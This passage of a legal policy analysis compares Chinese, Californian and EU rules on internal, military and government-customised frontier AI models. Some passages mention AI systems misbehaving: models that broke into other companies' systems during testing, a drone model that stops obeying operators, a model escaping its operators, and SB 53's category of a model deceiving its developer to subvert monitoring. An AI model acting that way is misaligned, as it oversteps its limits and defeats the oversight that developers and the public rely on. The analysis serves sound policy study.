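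Some projects also need a second review by experts whom a ministry or provincial government organises. There are three kinds:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

All three entries cover the *development* of these systems, as an explanation in China Electronics News also makes clear, so the duty applies even before launch. A large language model that writes persuasive text in volume seems to fall under the second entry even if nobody outside the company can use it. An autonomous agent that only writes code fits the third less clearly.

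This second review matters more for exempt work. A project can skip it if the state already regulates the activity through registration or approval and that process covers compliance with ethical requirements. The rules list generative AI services as one example. A company preparing a public chatbot may therefore be able to skip the outside review by relying on its registration, but a company that keeps a similar model in-house has no registration and, on paper, can still face the review.

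Geopolitechs compares the system to the "dynamic regulation" of pharmaceuticals. Both involve repeated reviews, but most AI projects need approval only from the developer's own committee, whereas drug companies do not approve their own drugs. The 2023 rules require the committee to have at least seven members, including some from other organisations, and it is supposed to work independently. But the company pays for the committee and decides whether a project is risky enough to send to it.

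The review also has a different aim from a frontier safety assessment. In its introduction to an earlier draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes the review as a check that AI neither endangers lives nor undermines the Party-led social order. Under the heading of controllability, a committee could ask whether a model helps people build biological weapons or breaks out of its test environment. But the rules require neither test and set no threshold of computing power above which a developer must run one.

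The system is so new that it is still unclear how strictly committees apply the rules. In May 2026 the ministry started a pilot programme in the provinces that host national AI pilot zones, partly to work out how to carry out the reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

### Data law, cybersecurity law and the safety standard

An exempt developer must still obey China's general laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity. These laws cover what a company does with data and networks, whether or not it has launched a product. A laboratory that trains an internal model on hospital records must handle those records lawfully and secure its network, just as it would for a public model.

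The Cybersecurity Law's first amendments since enactment also came into force on 1 January 2026. They add an article on AI, raise fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties and extend the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The AI provisions support basic research, algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure, and emphasise ethics, risk monitoring and safety oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *Key amendments to China's cybersecurity law* (2025). These provisions seem to set out a programme for the state more than duties for developers. They matter for exempt work because they give regulators a basis in national statute for rules on AI risk that could cover systems not offered to the public. The higher fines also apply to laboratories with poor security, whether or not they offer a public service.

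Registration requirements and safety standards mostly apply to AI services rather than to the models themselves. Zhong Lun explains that companies must submit a security assessment before a service goes online and file the algorithm within ten working days after it starts. Neither duty applies to a model that is not offered as a service.

The national safety standard for generative AI is also written for services, but it has some influence on how models are trained. The final version, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, includes procedures for keeping personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of training data. Such material is hard to remove from a finished model, so a developer that hopes to launch has to consider the standard before training. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their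 models quickly. A developer with no plans to launch has even less reason to follow them.

### The promise of a comprehensive law

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, told a press conference that China would speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The justice minister had spoken in the spring of faster research on AI legislation, and the NDRC had promised in July to speed up the law. Caixin noted that China still had no national statute devoted to AI.

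ifeng's *中国给AI装上"安全阀* (2026) reports further details from Wang. Developers and operators would have to manage risks more actively and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and guidance, and individual industries would get regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can try out products under supervision with lighter rules. The article ranks the plan among the world's most comprehensive AI safety frameworks, which is premature because nobody has published the law's text.

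The phrase "whole life cycle" matters for the exemption because a life cycle starts with design and training. Standards that covered all of it would apply to models that no customer has used, and could require developers to test a model before using it internally or to protect its weights against theft. A duty to disclose incidents would change more, because the Interim Measures do not currently require a developer to tell anyone if its unreleased model attacks another company's computers during a test, though other laws might.

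But Wang's statement is also consistent with a much smaller change. The standards could be voluntary. The new law could also copy Article 2's exemption, in which case "life cycle" would mean only the life cycle of products that reach the public. Early wording can also change. On one interpretation, the April 2023 draft covered research too, but that coverage was removed within three months.

### The armed forces and state security

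The Interim Measures contain no military exemption and hardly need one. Article 2 covers only services offered to the public, so it is fairly safe to infer that the army's own use falls outside the Measures. The list of issuing bodies is consistent with this, since it includes the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, but not the Ministry of National Defence or the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency.

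The Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, sets the rules for the military. Under Article 54 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, the Commission writes its own measures for military data, according to the Cyber Policy Portal's copy of the law. Article 53 applies the state secrets law to any data processing that involves state secrets. Together, these articles would cover the satellite images or intercepted messages on which an army might train a model. They do not specify who must test the finished model or what tests it must pass before a unit can use it.

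China's exemption is simpler for commercial developers than the EU's because it does not depend on whether the purpose is exclusively military. If a Chinese company runs a public chatbot and adapts the same model for the army, the rules cover the chatbot but not the army's version, even if most of the company's business is civilian.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a military unit can download them and adapt the model on its own servers without the developer's help and without telling anyone. Contracts and tenders can show that the armed forces have bought a commercial model or asked for one by name, but they don't cover this kind of use. They are also weak evidence that a system went into service after it was ordered, so estimates of military use based on them could be too low or too high.

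The ethics rules are less favorable to military contractors. The 2026 text has no military exception and applies to enterprises in general, so a private company developing a targeting system for the army appears to need an ethics review like any other developer. The 2023 rules, which fill gaps in the 2026 text, require only that matters involving national security or state secrets be handled properly and according to law. That could mean a confidential review, or it could give a company grounds to withhold the project from its ethics committee.

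The rules also let departments under the State Council, China's cabinet, replace the general ethics procedure with special provisions for their own fields, provided these are consistent with the spirit of that procedure. The Ministry of State Security is one such department, so it could presumably write its own version. The Central Military Commission is not under the State Council, so it does not have this option. Still, it seems unlikely that a civilian industry ministry could impose ethics reviews on the army's own laboratories, whatever the text implies.

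### The case for the exemption and the case against

The best argument for the exemption is that the Interim Measures mainly regulate content. A model that produces a banned political statement in a laboratory has not spread it to anybody. Making developers filter every experimental version would take time and protect no users. It could also hinder safety work, because researchers sometimes need to see what a model does without its filters.

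The exemption can also be defended on economic grounds. Many companies that use AI internally have no specialist lawyers, and a rule that made each of them a provider would discourage ordinary uses such as summarising documents. Chinese developers also faced American chip controls, which gave the government another reason not to slow them down. ifeng cites research by MIT and Hugging Face in which Chinese open models took 17.1 percent of global downloads over the past year, ahead of the American share of 15.8 percent. The rules therefore did not prevent Chinese developers from succeeding, but these figures are poor evidence that the exemption caused their success, since the same companies benefited from state support, skilled engineers and a large home market.

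The case against the exemption is that some dangers arise before a public launch. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 did so during testing. A thief can steal an unreleased model's weights, and a company's own staff can misuse the model. A developer may also give an internal model more freedom than one it offers to customers, for instance by letting it run experiments or change the company's code. The exemption covers all of this, and because it has no upper limit, it treats a student's small language model the same as the most capable system in the country.

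Defenders can correctly answer that the ethics review partly covers this stage. The review can stop a dangerous project before training begins, and California's SB 53 gives no authority that power. But the reviewer is usually the developer's own committee, and no rule requires it to look for the dangers at issue.

Deleting the exemption would do little about catastrophic risk, because the Measures do not deal with it. A laboratory that lost its exemption would mainly have to follow content rules, and would have to set up a complaints desk even for a model without users. China could keep the exemption from the content rules and still regulate laboratories by imposing separate duties on the most capable models from the start of training. The life-cycle standards that Wang promised could do this, but only if they are binding and apply to models that the public never uses.

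## 2024–2026: California's clauses for the federal government

A US state has little authority over the federal government, which is also an important customer of California's AI companies. China's regulators did not have this problem. California's legislators first dealt with it in Senate Bill 1047, a frontier AI bill that they passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 53, a less strict bill that became law a year later, has a similar clause on federal contracts and adds an exclusion for federal activity.

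### The contract clause in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. One section contained all of these duties and ended with an exemption. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the section did not apply to products or services to the extent that its requirements "would strictly conflict with the terms of a contract" between the developer and a federal body.

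The next sentence limited the exemption by applying the duties to any use that was not the subject of a federal contract, even if a federal body had already developed, trained or used the model. A company that built a model for the Pentagon and also sold it to hospitals could not have claimed that the hospital product was exempt.

The bill would also not have covered government developers, such as federal employees training a model themselves. It regulated "persons", which the final text in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) defines as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies. The bill could still have covered a private company that runs a federal laboratory, such as the one that runs Lawrence Livermore, the nuclear-weapons laboratory east of San Francisco. SB 53 also regulates "persons" but does not define the word.

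SB 1047's definition of critical harm did not exclude harm from federal activity. That exclusion came only with SB 53.

### What legislators added in September 2025

SB 53 began as a short bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The version in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) has no clause on federal contracts or federal activity. In July the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, added safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting. The July text already let developers redact documents for national security and excluded supplying a model for evaluation from its definition of "deploy", according to the first of two analyses titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The July text's definition of catastrophic risk still had no exclusion for the federal government.

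The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called this definition too broad. Their letter, which the committee reprinted, suggested excluding several categories, including "publicly available data", "nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation" (apparently a misprint for federal operations). On 5 September legislators added three exclusions to the definition, for information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and "lawful activity of the federal government".

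The close match suggests that the letter had some influence. But only the exclusion for federal activity was new. SB 1047 had already excluded public information and immaterial contributions, so legislators may have taken those two exclusions from their earlier text.

The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), describes other ways the September amendments weakened the bill. They removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made assessments of internal use confidential. They also limited a requirement in the July text that developers report any theft of a model's weights, so that developers have to report a theft only if it results in death or injury. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB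 53* (2025).

The committee's list of changes mentions the exclusion for federal activity but not the contract clause, which is Section 5(d) of the final law. The clause applies to the whole act, including its whistleblower protections, whereas SB 1047's version applied only to the section on safety duties. It also lacks the earlier version's sentence that kept other uses of the same model under the law.

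That missing sentence could matter because a military version and a public version of a model may share nearly all of their weights, so a contract that keeps facts about the military version secret may also cover facts about the public one. A company could try to use such a contract to avoid its duties for the public version under SB 53, which SB 1047 would not have allowed. The words "to the extent" in SB 53 do limit the exemption to whatever part of a duty conflicts with the contract.

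On the other hand, SB 53 creates fewer conflicts than SB 1047 would have, because it doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. SB 1047's shutdown requirement might have clashed with a contract that guaranteed the army uninterrupted service.

### "Lawful activity of the federal government"

Most military uses of a model would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk even without the exclusion for federal activity. Suppose that officers use a model to help choose targets for an airstrike that kills 60 people. The incident would not meet the definition, because people made the decisions and the weapons were conventional, so the developer would have no duty to assess this risk.

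The exclusion matters in a smaller set of cases, including some of the most dangerous uses. A federal laboratory might use a model to design nuclear warheads, or the military might let a model conduct cyberattacks without supervision. Either could lead to mass deaths of a kind the definition covers, but the exclusion lets a developer leave these risks out of its safety framework and risk assessments as long as the activity is lawful.

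The exclusion covers activity "of" the federal government and doesn't mention contractors, which leaves room for argument. If a company trains a weapons-design model at its own offices for a federal customer, the training is arguably the company's activity and falls outside the exclusion. A broader reading would treat anything done for the government as the government's own activity. The text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) favours the narrow reading, because Section 5(b) tells courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and a wide exclusion would work against those purposes.

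The word "lawful" is also difficult to apply, because a developer must decide in advance whether a customer's activity will be lawful, perhaps without knowing what a classified programme does. If California's attorney general disagreed with the developer, the state would have to persuade a court that a federal operation was illegal to win a case about a company's paperwork. An attorney general seems unlikely to try this often.

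The last is "from". Foreign spies might steal a model's weights from a military network, or the model might escape from its operators during a lawful operation. The government's activity would be the setting in both cases, but the danger would come from the theft or the escape. The better interpretation is probably that these risks remain in the definition, so a large developer must still assess them.

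The whistleblower chapter has the same exclusion. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn of a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A warning about a lawful but reckless federal use does not qualify. These employees are also protected if they report a violation of the act itself, and California's older whistleblower law still applies.

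In his 2024 veto message, which the committee quotes, Newsom disagreed with people who say California should not regulate the "potential national security implications of this technology". The exclusion is consistent with that position if one separates two kinds of security risk. California still asks developers to consider whether terrorists could use their models to build a weapon, but not what the federal government might lawfully do with them.

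### A model adapted for an intelligence agency

No clause in SB 53 exempts a model just because it has been customised for the government. Suppose Tamarack, the imaginary company whose model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, adapts that model for an intelligence agency. It uses another 10^24 operations to train the model on intelligence reports, removes some of the model's refusals to discuss weapons, and installs the result on a classified network.

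The adapted version is a frontier model, because SB 53 counts the original training as well as later fine-tuning. Tamarack's safety framework must therefore cover it. The result would probably be different if a defence contractor had bought the original model and adapted it, because the contractor would have used only 10^24 operations itself, far below the threshold for a frontier developer. The trade groups had asked for a clear statement that the original developer isn't responsible for models that unaffiliated firms have substantially modified. SB 53 doesn't include one, so it is uncertain whether Tamarack would have duties for the contractor's version.

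Next, Tamarack has to work out whether it has "deployed" the model, since the duty to publish a transparency report depends on this. Deploying a model means supplying it to a third party, such as a federal agency, even if the public never gets it. But supplying it for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model does not count, so Tamarack has not deployed it if the agency only tests it for dangerous capabilities.

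A trial is harder to classify. Agencies often buy new technology through prototype agreements, in which the supplier improves a product while the agency tries it out. Evaluation may well be the primary purpose in the first weeks, but that would be hard to argue after analysts have relied on the model for their daily work for a year. SB 53 sets no time limit and does not specify who decides what the primary purpose is.

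Even if Tamarack has deployed the model, it needs a separate report only if the model is a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. SB 53 does not define that phrase but requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so each company in effect writes its own test. If Tamarack's test covers only gains in capability, the agency's version might not qualify, since the extra training was small. If the test also covers safeguards, the version probably would qualify, because a model that answers questions about weapons can be more dangerous than one with the same knowledge that refuses.

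Tamarack has some reason to avoid a conveniently narrow test. Its framework is public, so outsiders can criticise it, and the state can seek penalties if Tamarack breaks its own rules. The company also must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. A public claim that all its models refuse to help with weapons would be false if the agency's version did help, though an attorney general would have to learn about that version before taking action.

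### Which contract terms conflict with SB 53

If Tamarack does owe a report, it might argue that its contract with the agency prevents publication. The clause requires a *strict* conflict, another term that SB 53 doesn't define. It most naturally means that the company cannot obey both the contract and the law. On that reading, Tamarack must still meet a duty that is merely expensive or embarrassing.

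The act's redaction clause makes such conflicts rarer. If the agency classifies the model's intended uses, Tamarack can black out that part of its published report and comply with both the act and the secrecy term. But the clause covers only documents that developers publish. SB 53 has no equivalent for incident reports or for the summaries of internal-use risk that go to the state, so a secrecy term is more likely to create a strict conflict there.

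| Term in Tamarack's contract | Duty under SB 53 | Strict conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical details are secret | Publish a transparency report | Probably not, since Tamarack can redact them |
| The model's existence is secret | Publish a transparency report | Probably |
| Tamarack must destroy its records when the contract ends | Keep unredacted documents for five years | Yes, for those records |
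| Tamarack may not tell state officials about incidents | Report incidents within 15 days | Yes, for incidents under the contract |
| Staff may discuss the work only with federal officials | Let certain employees report dangers to the attorney general | Yes, but they may still report to a federal authority |
| The agency may use the model for any lawful purpose | Follow the safety framework | Usually not, since SB 53 bans no uses |

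The last row depends on what the company has promised. Suppose Tamarack's framework commits it to blocking help with biological weapons in every version of its models, and the contract requires it to remove the block. Tamarack would have to break one or the other unless it changed the framework, which it could do if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. A court might therefore decide that the conflict was not strict.

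The contract clause may add little for classified information, because federal law already restricts who can receive it and SB 53 gives way to federal law. The clause matters more for restrictions that no statute requires, such as an agency's promise to keep a supplier's performance problems confidential. It applies regardless of whether the agency needed the restriction or the company requested it. A developer that does not want to report incidents to California could propose a secrecy term itself, and an agency might see no reason to refuse.

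The clause also leaves a gap, because it covers only contracts "between a federal government entity and a frontier developer". If Tamarack supplies the model through a defence contractor, it may have no contract with the government. The contractor would probably have to pass the agency's secrecy terms on to Tamarack, but on a literal reading of the clause, those terms would not excuse Tamarack from anything. It would have to rely on redaction or federal law.

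### Which incidents a developer must still report

Only two of SB 53's four types of critical safety incident depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. One is actual harm from such a risk. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Neither has to be reported if the risk comes solely from lawful federal activity.

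The remaining two types of incident are theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights, and loss of control of a model. Both require a death or an injury, but neither definition mentions catastrophic risk, so the exclusion for federal activity does not affect them. If Tamarack's model ran a military drone, stopped obeying its operators and injured one soldier, Tamarack would have to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, unless the contract strictly conflicted with this duty.

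The larger obstacle may be that the developer never learns of an incident. On a classified network, the agency, not the developer, may hold the records of what the model did. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and the law doesn't expressly require customers to tell the developer about one. If the agency investigated the drone accident itself and kept the findings secret, Tamarack might never have to report it.

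The wording on deception also fits government networks badly. It covers a model that deceives "the frontier developer" to subvert "the controls or monitoring of its frontier developer". If an agency runs the monitoring and the model deceives the agency's staff, the wording does not cover the incident.

The 24-hour warning about an imminent risk of death or serious injury can go to a federal authority, so a contract that bars contact with the state need not prevent it. All incident reporting could also legally stay within the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting scheme as equivalent to California's if its requirements are at least about as strict and it is intended to address catastrophic risk. Developers that declare their intent to follow the scheme then count as complying with California's incident-reporting duties, even if the state receives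 no reports. If the federal government set up a classified reporting channel that met these conditions, California could accept it.

The trade groups were still worried about the security of the information that does go to the state. In their September letter, they warned that the office would have to protect internal-use summaries from foreign adversaries and cybercriminals, and that weak protection could make the public less safe. To address this risk, SB 53 restricts access to staff who need the information. Officials must also strongly consider national security before passing incident reports to other agencies or the legislature.

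### Why a state can do little about federal bodies

California could not have regulated the Pentagon, because the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity bars states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or its contractors. The doctrine goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the US Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank.

The leading recent case is *United States v. Washington* (2022). A Washington State law made it easier for people who had worked for federal contractors at Hanford, a former nuclear-weapons site, to claim compensation for illness, but did not do the same for other workers in the state. The Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down because it singled out the federal government and its contractors for a burden.

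Despite that ruling, a state can generally apply the same rules to federal contractors as to everyone else, provided the rules do not interfere too much with the federal government's work. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Court narrowly upheld state rules that made out-of-state suppliers label the alcohol they sold to military bases and report their sales to the state. But in *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), it held that Arkansas could not require a state licence from a contractor building at an air force base, because the federal government had its own way of deciding which contractors were fit for the job.

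SB 53 looks more like the reporting rules than the licence. It applies to every frontier developer, whoever its customers are, and mainly requires documents. California could probably have made a Pentagon contractor publish a safety framework without any special clause, but it probably could not have ordered a federal laboratory to file reports or required state approval before the Pentagon used a model.

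California therefore seems to have conceded somewhat more in the federal clauses than the Constitution requires. It might have been able to make a company assess the risks of its work for federal customers, as long as it required the same for other customers. But the constitutional limit is uncertain, and the Justice Department would have had a good reason to sue. By writing the limits into the law, legislators gave the department less reason to do so. They also avoided a dispute over classified programmes, where the state would have been in a weak position. The drawback is that the state's public account of AI risk can leave out how the federal government uses the technology.

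### If Congress acts

Section 5(e) provides that SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. SB 1047 had the same clause. California gives up little by including it, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme whether or not a state agrees. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot normally preempt a state statute without authority from Congress.

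SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the act's definitions, to align them with any federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow. When Newsom signed the act, he wrote that if the federal government adopted standards that matched or exceeded California's protections, the state would take further action to align its own law with them, CIO Dive reports.

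The same article describes a bipartisan bill that would require frontier developers to join a Department of Energy programme that evaluates advanced models. Such a programme would face fewer obstacles with government-customised models than California does. The department runs the nuclear-weapons laboratories and employs people cleared to handle secret information, so a company could not easily cite secrecy as a reason to withhold a model from it.

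A federal law could also widen the gap. If Congress overrode state rules on frontier models and excluded military and intelligence work from its own rules, the duties that SB 53 still imposes on government-customised models would disappear. Those include reporting incidents that involve death or injury, and addressing theft and loss of control in the framework.

### Research and universities

SB 53 has no general exemption for research, so its duties apply whether a company wants to sell a frontier model or only study it. The clause on outside evaluators accommodates some research, and under another clause a developer need not report that a model deceived it during a test designed to provoke deception. Neither clause exempts the developer from having a safety framework or from reporting a death.

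Universities get no special treatment either. A private university such as Stanford has far more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so if it trained a model above the threshold, it would be a *large* frontier developer with the same duties as OpenAI. This is odd, because the law also plans a public computing cluster for researchers, preferably at the University of California. The lack of an exemption has little practical effect for now, because companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training such models, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The University of California supported the bill.

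Unlike SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are engaged in academic research. Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments that kept this exemption but brought the rest of the act much closer to SB 53.

The New York clause depends on both the institution and the activity. A university that sold access to its model would lose the exemption for that business, and a company's research laboratory could not claim it at all, even for work identical to a university's. The clause also has no upper limit on capability, so a university could train the most powerful model in the country without a safety framework. California's approach seems better here, since stolen weights would pose the same risk whether they came from a university or a company.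 If the paperwork became a burden for universities, legislators could lighten it and still require them to secure the weights and report incidents.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. SB 53 is a poor basis for an allegation like that because it does not require safeguards to be adequate.

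A claim under SB 53 would therefore need a narrower theory. The state could try to show that OpenAI had broken a commitment in its published framework, for example on how it manages risk from models it uses internally. This would be more promising because the state would not have to prove that anyone was hurt.

The state could also argue that OpenAI failed to report a critical safety incident, but the definitions make that difficult. The break-in would have had to cause a death or injury, cause a catastrophic risk to materialise, or involve a model that deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased such a risk. A serious attack on another company's computers does not by itself meet any of these tests. OpenAI might cite the exemption for evaluations, since the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, but a test of hacking skill is not obviously "designed to elicit" deception of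 the developer.

Even a successful claim would bring the state at most $1 million per violation. The penalties section does not mention court orders to change a company's practices, so California would probably need to rely on other state law to make OpenAI test its models differently.

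## 2025–2026: What "exclusively military" means for a general-purpose model in the EU

SB 53 excuses a company from a duty only where a federal contract strictly conflicts with it. The AI Act's military exclusion instead depends on whether a system serves "exclusively" military, defence or national-security purposes. That test is awkward to apply to a model that can both draft emails and summarise intelligence reports. Developers of such models face a further problem, because the exclusion mentions AI systems but not AI models.

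### The Commission's reading of "exclusively"

The most detailed official reading is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* of 4 February 2025. These non-binding guidelines explain the Act's bans, such as those on social scoring and on most police use of live facial recognition in public, so their examples involve surveillance more than chatbots. But Article 2(3) applies to the whole Act, so the same reasoning should hold for a system built on a general-purpose model.

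The Commission looks at what a system is for or how it is used, not at who uses it. If an intelligence agency hires a private company to gather intelligence by identifying people remotely in real time, the company's use is outside the Act, just as the agency's own would be. But the guidelines list humanitarian purposes among those that bring a military system into scope, so soldiers who used a reconnaissance system to find flood victims would apparently need one that complied with the Act.

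The guidelines repeat *Recital 24*'s rule that even temporary civilian or police use brings a military system into scope, and add that the new user must check compliance beforehand. That could be a heavy burden. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so a police force that borrowed an army's tool might have to account for training data it had never seen.

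The seller of a dual-use system must comply with the Act. In the guidelines' example, a biometric identification system is offered for both law enforcement and national security, and an intelligence agency can still use it for national security without following the Act. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European land forces, also places dual-use AI within the Act's scope.

A provider can influence whether its system qualifies as exclusively military, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that markets a tool only to defence ministries and forbids other uses has a good claim to the exclusion. But those terms don't exempt a customer who breaks them. In another of the Commission's examples, an employer may not use a system to read workers' emotions, even if the provider's terms already forbid it.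 By the same logic, a police force that ignored a "military use only" clause would still be subject to the Act.

The guidelines repeat the Court of Justice's narrow definition of national security and add that road safety and the administration of justice fall outside it. The Act still covers the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. The guidelines do not define "military", so the question ECNL (2022) raised about peacekeepers who use facial recognition remains open.

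One way to keep a military product exempt is to sell it separately from the civilian version. *EPMwDC Case, Comparative, and Content analysis*, from Mykolas Romeris University (MRU) in Lithuania, uses the example of a start-up whose device detects cameras pointed at a computer screen. The start-up sells one version to banks and another to the defence ministry and NATO allies. The ministry's version falls under national law as long as it is exclusively for defence, but marketing the civilian version to the police as well would make the Act apply in full. Splitting the product works less well for a chatbot than for a camera detector, because the chatbot's civilian and military versions may run on the same general-purpose model, which the Act regulates separately.

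### "AI systems" and "AI models"

Article 2 specifies what each of its exclusions covers. The wording below is from Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026.

| Provision | What it excludes or protects |
|---|---|
| Article 2(3), powers clause | Areas outside EU law; governments' national-security powers |
| Article 2(3), purpose clause | "AI systems" for exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes |
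| Article 2(3), output clause | "AI systems" abroad whose output serves only those purposes in the EU |
| Article 2(6) | "AI systems or AI models" solely for scientific research |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing or development of "AI systems or AI models" before release |
| Article 2(12) | Most "AI systems" released under open-source licences |

The natural inference is that legislators wrote "models" where they meant to include them, so an exemption that mentions only systems does not cover models. On this reading, if a ministry builds a targeting system on a general-purpose model, the system is exempt, but the company that supplied the model keeps all its duties as a model provider. Those duties start when the provider places the model on the EU market, regardless of what a particular customer does with it afterward.

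Article 2(12), the open-source exclusion, supports this inference. It also excludes only "systems", and the Act has a separate, narrower exemption for open-source models. That exemption would be largely pointless if "systems" in Article 2(12) included models, and it would be odd for the same word to have a broader meaning in Article 2(3).

The July 2026 amendments did not change the wording of the military exclusion in Article 2(3). The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* sets the old and new text side by side and shows changes to paragraphs 2 and 7 and a new paragraph 13, but none to paragraph 3. Legislators therefore amended other parts of Article 2 without adding models to the military exclusion. This is weak evidence of what they wanted, since the package mainly postponed and simplified duties and perhaps nobody raised the point.

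Few commentators have addressed the question directly. One exception is Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*. Its entry on generative AI in classified environments says that exclusively national-security uses fall outside the Act, but that Chapter V, on general-purpose models, still applies to the model's provider. Modulos gives no argument for this view, and it sells compliance software, so it benefits when customers believe that more rules apply to them.

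The general structure of the Act supports the same reading, however. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the provider of a system and the provider of the model inside it can be different companies, with duties at both levels. The European Commission's AI Act service desk applies the same logic to AI agents, which usually contain a model and count as systems because they have an interface. Neither source is about military AI, but if the two sets of duties are separate for a bank's chatbot, merging them for a defence ministry's chatbot would need a justification.

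### Why the model might be exempt anyway

One possible reason is that the EU has no power to regulate defence. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, states that the AI Act "does not, and could never, apply directly to military or defense applications of AI". The Act's powers clause supports this argument, because it is not limited to systems and provides that the Act as a whole must not affect governments' national-security powers. If the AI Office demanded documents about a model that an intelligence agency had adapted, or ordered the provider to withdraw it, the government could object that the Office was interfering with those powers.

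But most of a provider's duties don't involve a ministry. When a company publishes a training summary for a model it sells to everyone, this doesn't change what any government can do. The February 2025 guidelines also cite the Court's case law against automatic security exemptions. The powers clause therefore looks more like a limit on particular enforcement measures than a general exemption for any provider with a defence customer. Cheverton's sentence includes the word "directly", and much of the paper is about indirect effects.

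The other reason is that the literal reading can produce strange results. It would exempt the software that guides a missile but still require the developer of the model inside it to publish a summary of the training content, even if that content was intercepted radio traffic. *Recital 24*'s reasons for the exclusion, such as the operational needs of security work, apply to a model as much as to the system around it. A court that gave more weight to the law's purpose than to its wording could decide that excluding a system also excludes its components.

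The literal reading seems stronger for a model on general sale, where the duties serve millions of civilian users and complying with them reveals little about any army. The argument that this reading leads to strange results gets stronger as the model becomes more specialised and more secret. The guidelines do not resolve the question, because the bans they explain apply only to systems, not to models.

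### A public model that an army also uses

Tamarack, the imaginary company whose model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, sells API access to anyone. A European army uses the model to plan fuel deliveries.

The army's use is exempt, as is military use of any civilian product. Tamarack's duties as a model provider stay the same, even under a broad view of national competence, because they arise from serving civilian customers.

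It is less certain how far Tamarack must consider the army's use of its model. A provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess the risks of the model's use. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the AI Act's definition of systemic risk does not exclude government activity. Based on the Act's wording, Tamarack should therefore consider what armed forces might do with the model. It may have little information about this, because the Act does not require the army to describe its use.

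### A version fine-tuned for defence

Now suppose Tamarack trains the model further on military manuals and field reports, using another 10^24 operations, and supplies the result only to a defence ministry. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* summarises, treat a provider's further development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, even after release. The defence version would therefore count as the same model, and Tamarack's documentation and risk assessment would have to take it into account.

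Tamarack would probably answer by citing the powers clause. If the field reports are classified, describing them to the AI Office could expose the ministry's work, and a government could reasonably object. That is a good reason to withhold the secret parts, but not to skip assessing the version, since Tamarack can test whether extra training has made a model more dangerous without sending the classified material to Brussels.

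The result changes if a defence contractor does the fine-tuning. The contractor has no duties as a model provider, because it uses only half a percent of the original training compute, far below the one-third threshold for modifiers. The system it builds is also exempt if it serves only the ministry. Tamarack remains responsible for the model it sold, but the contractor's version, which may be the most dangerous one, has no provider of its own under the model chapter.

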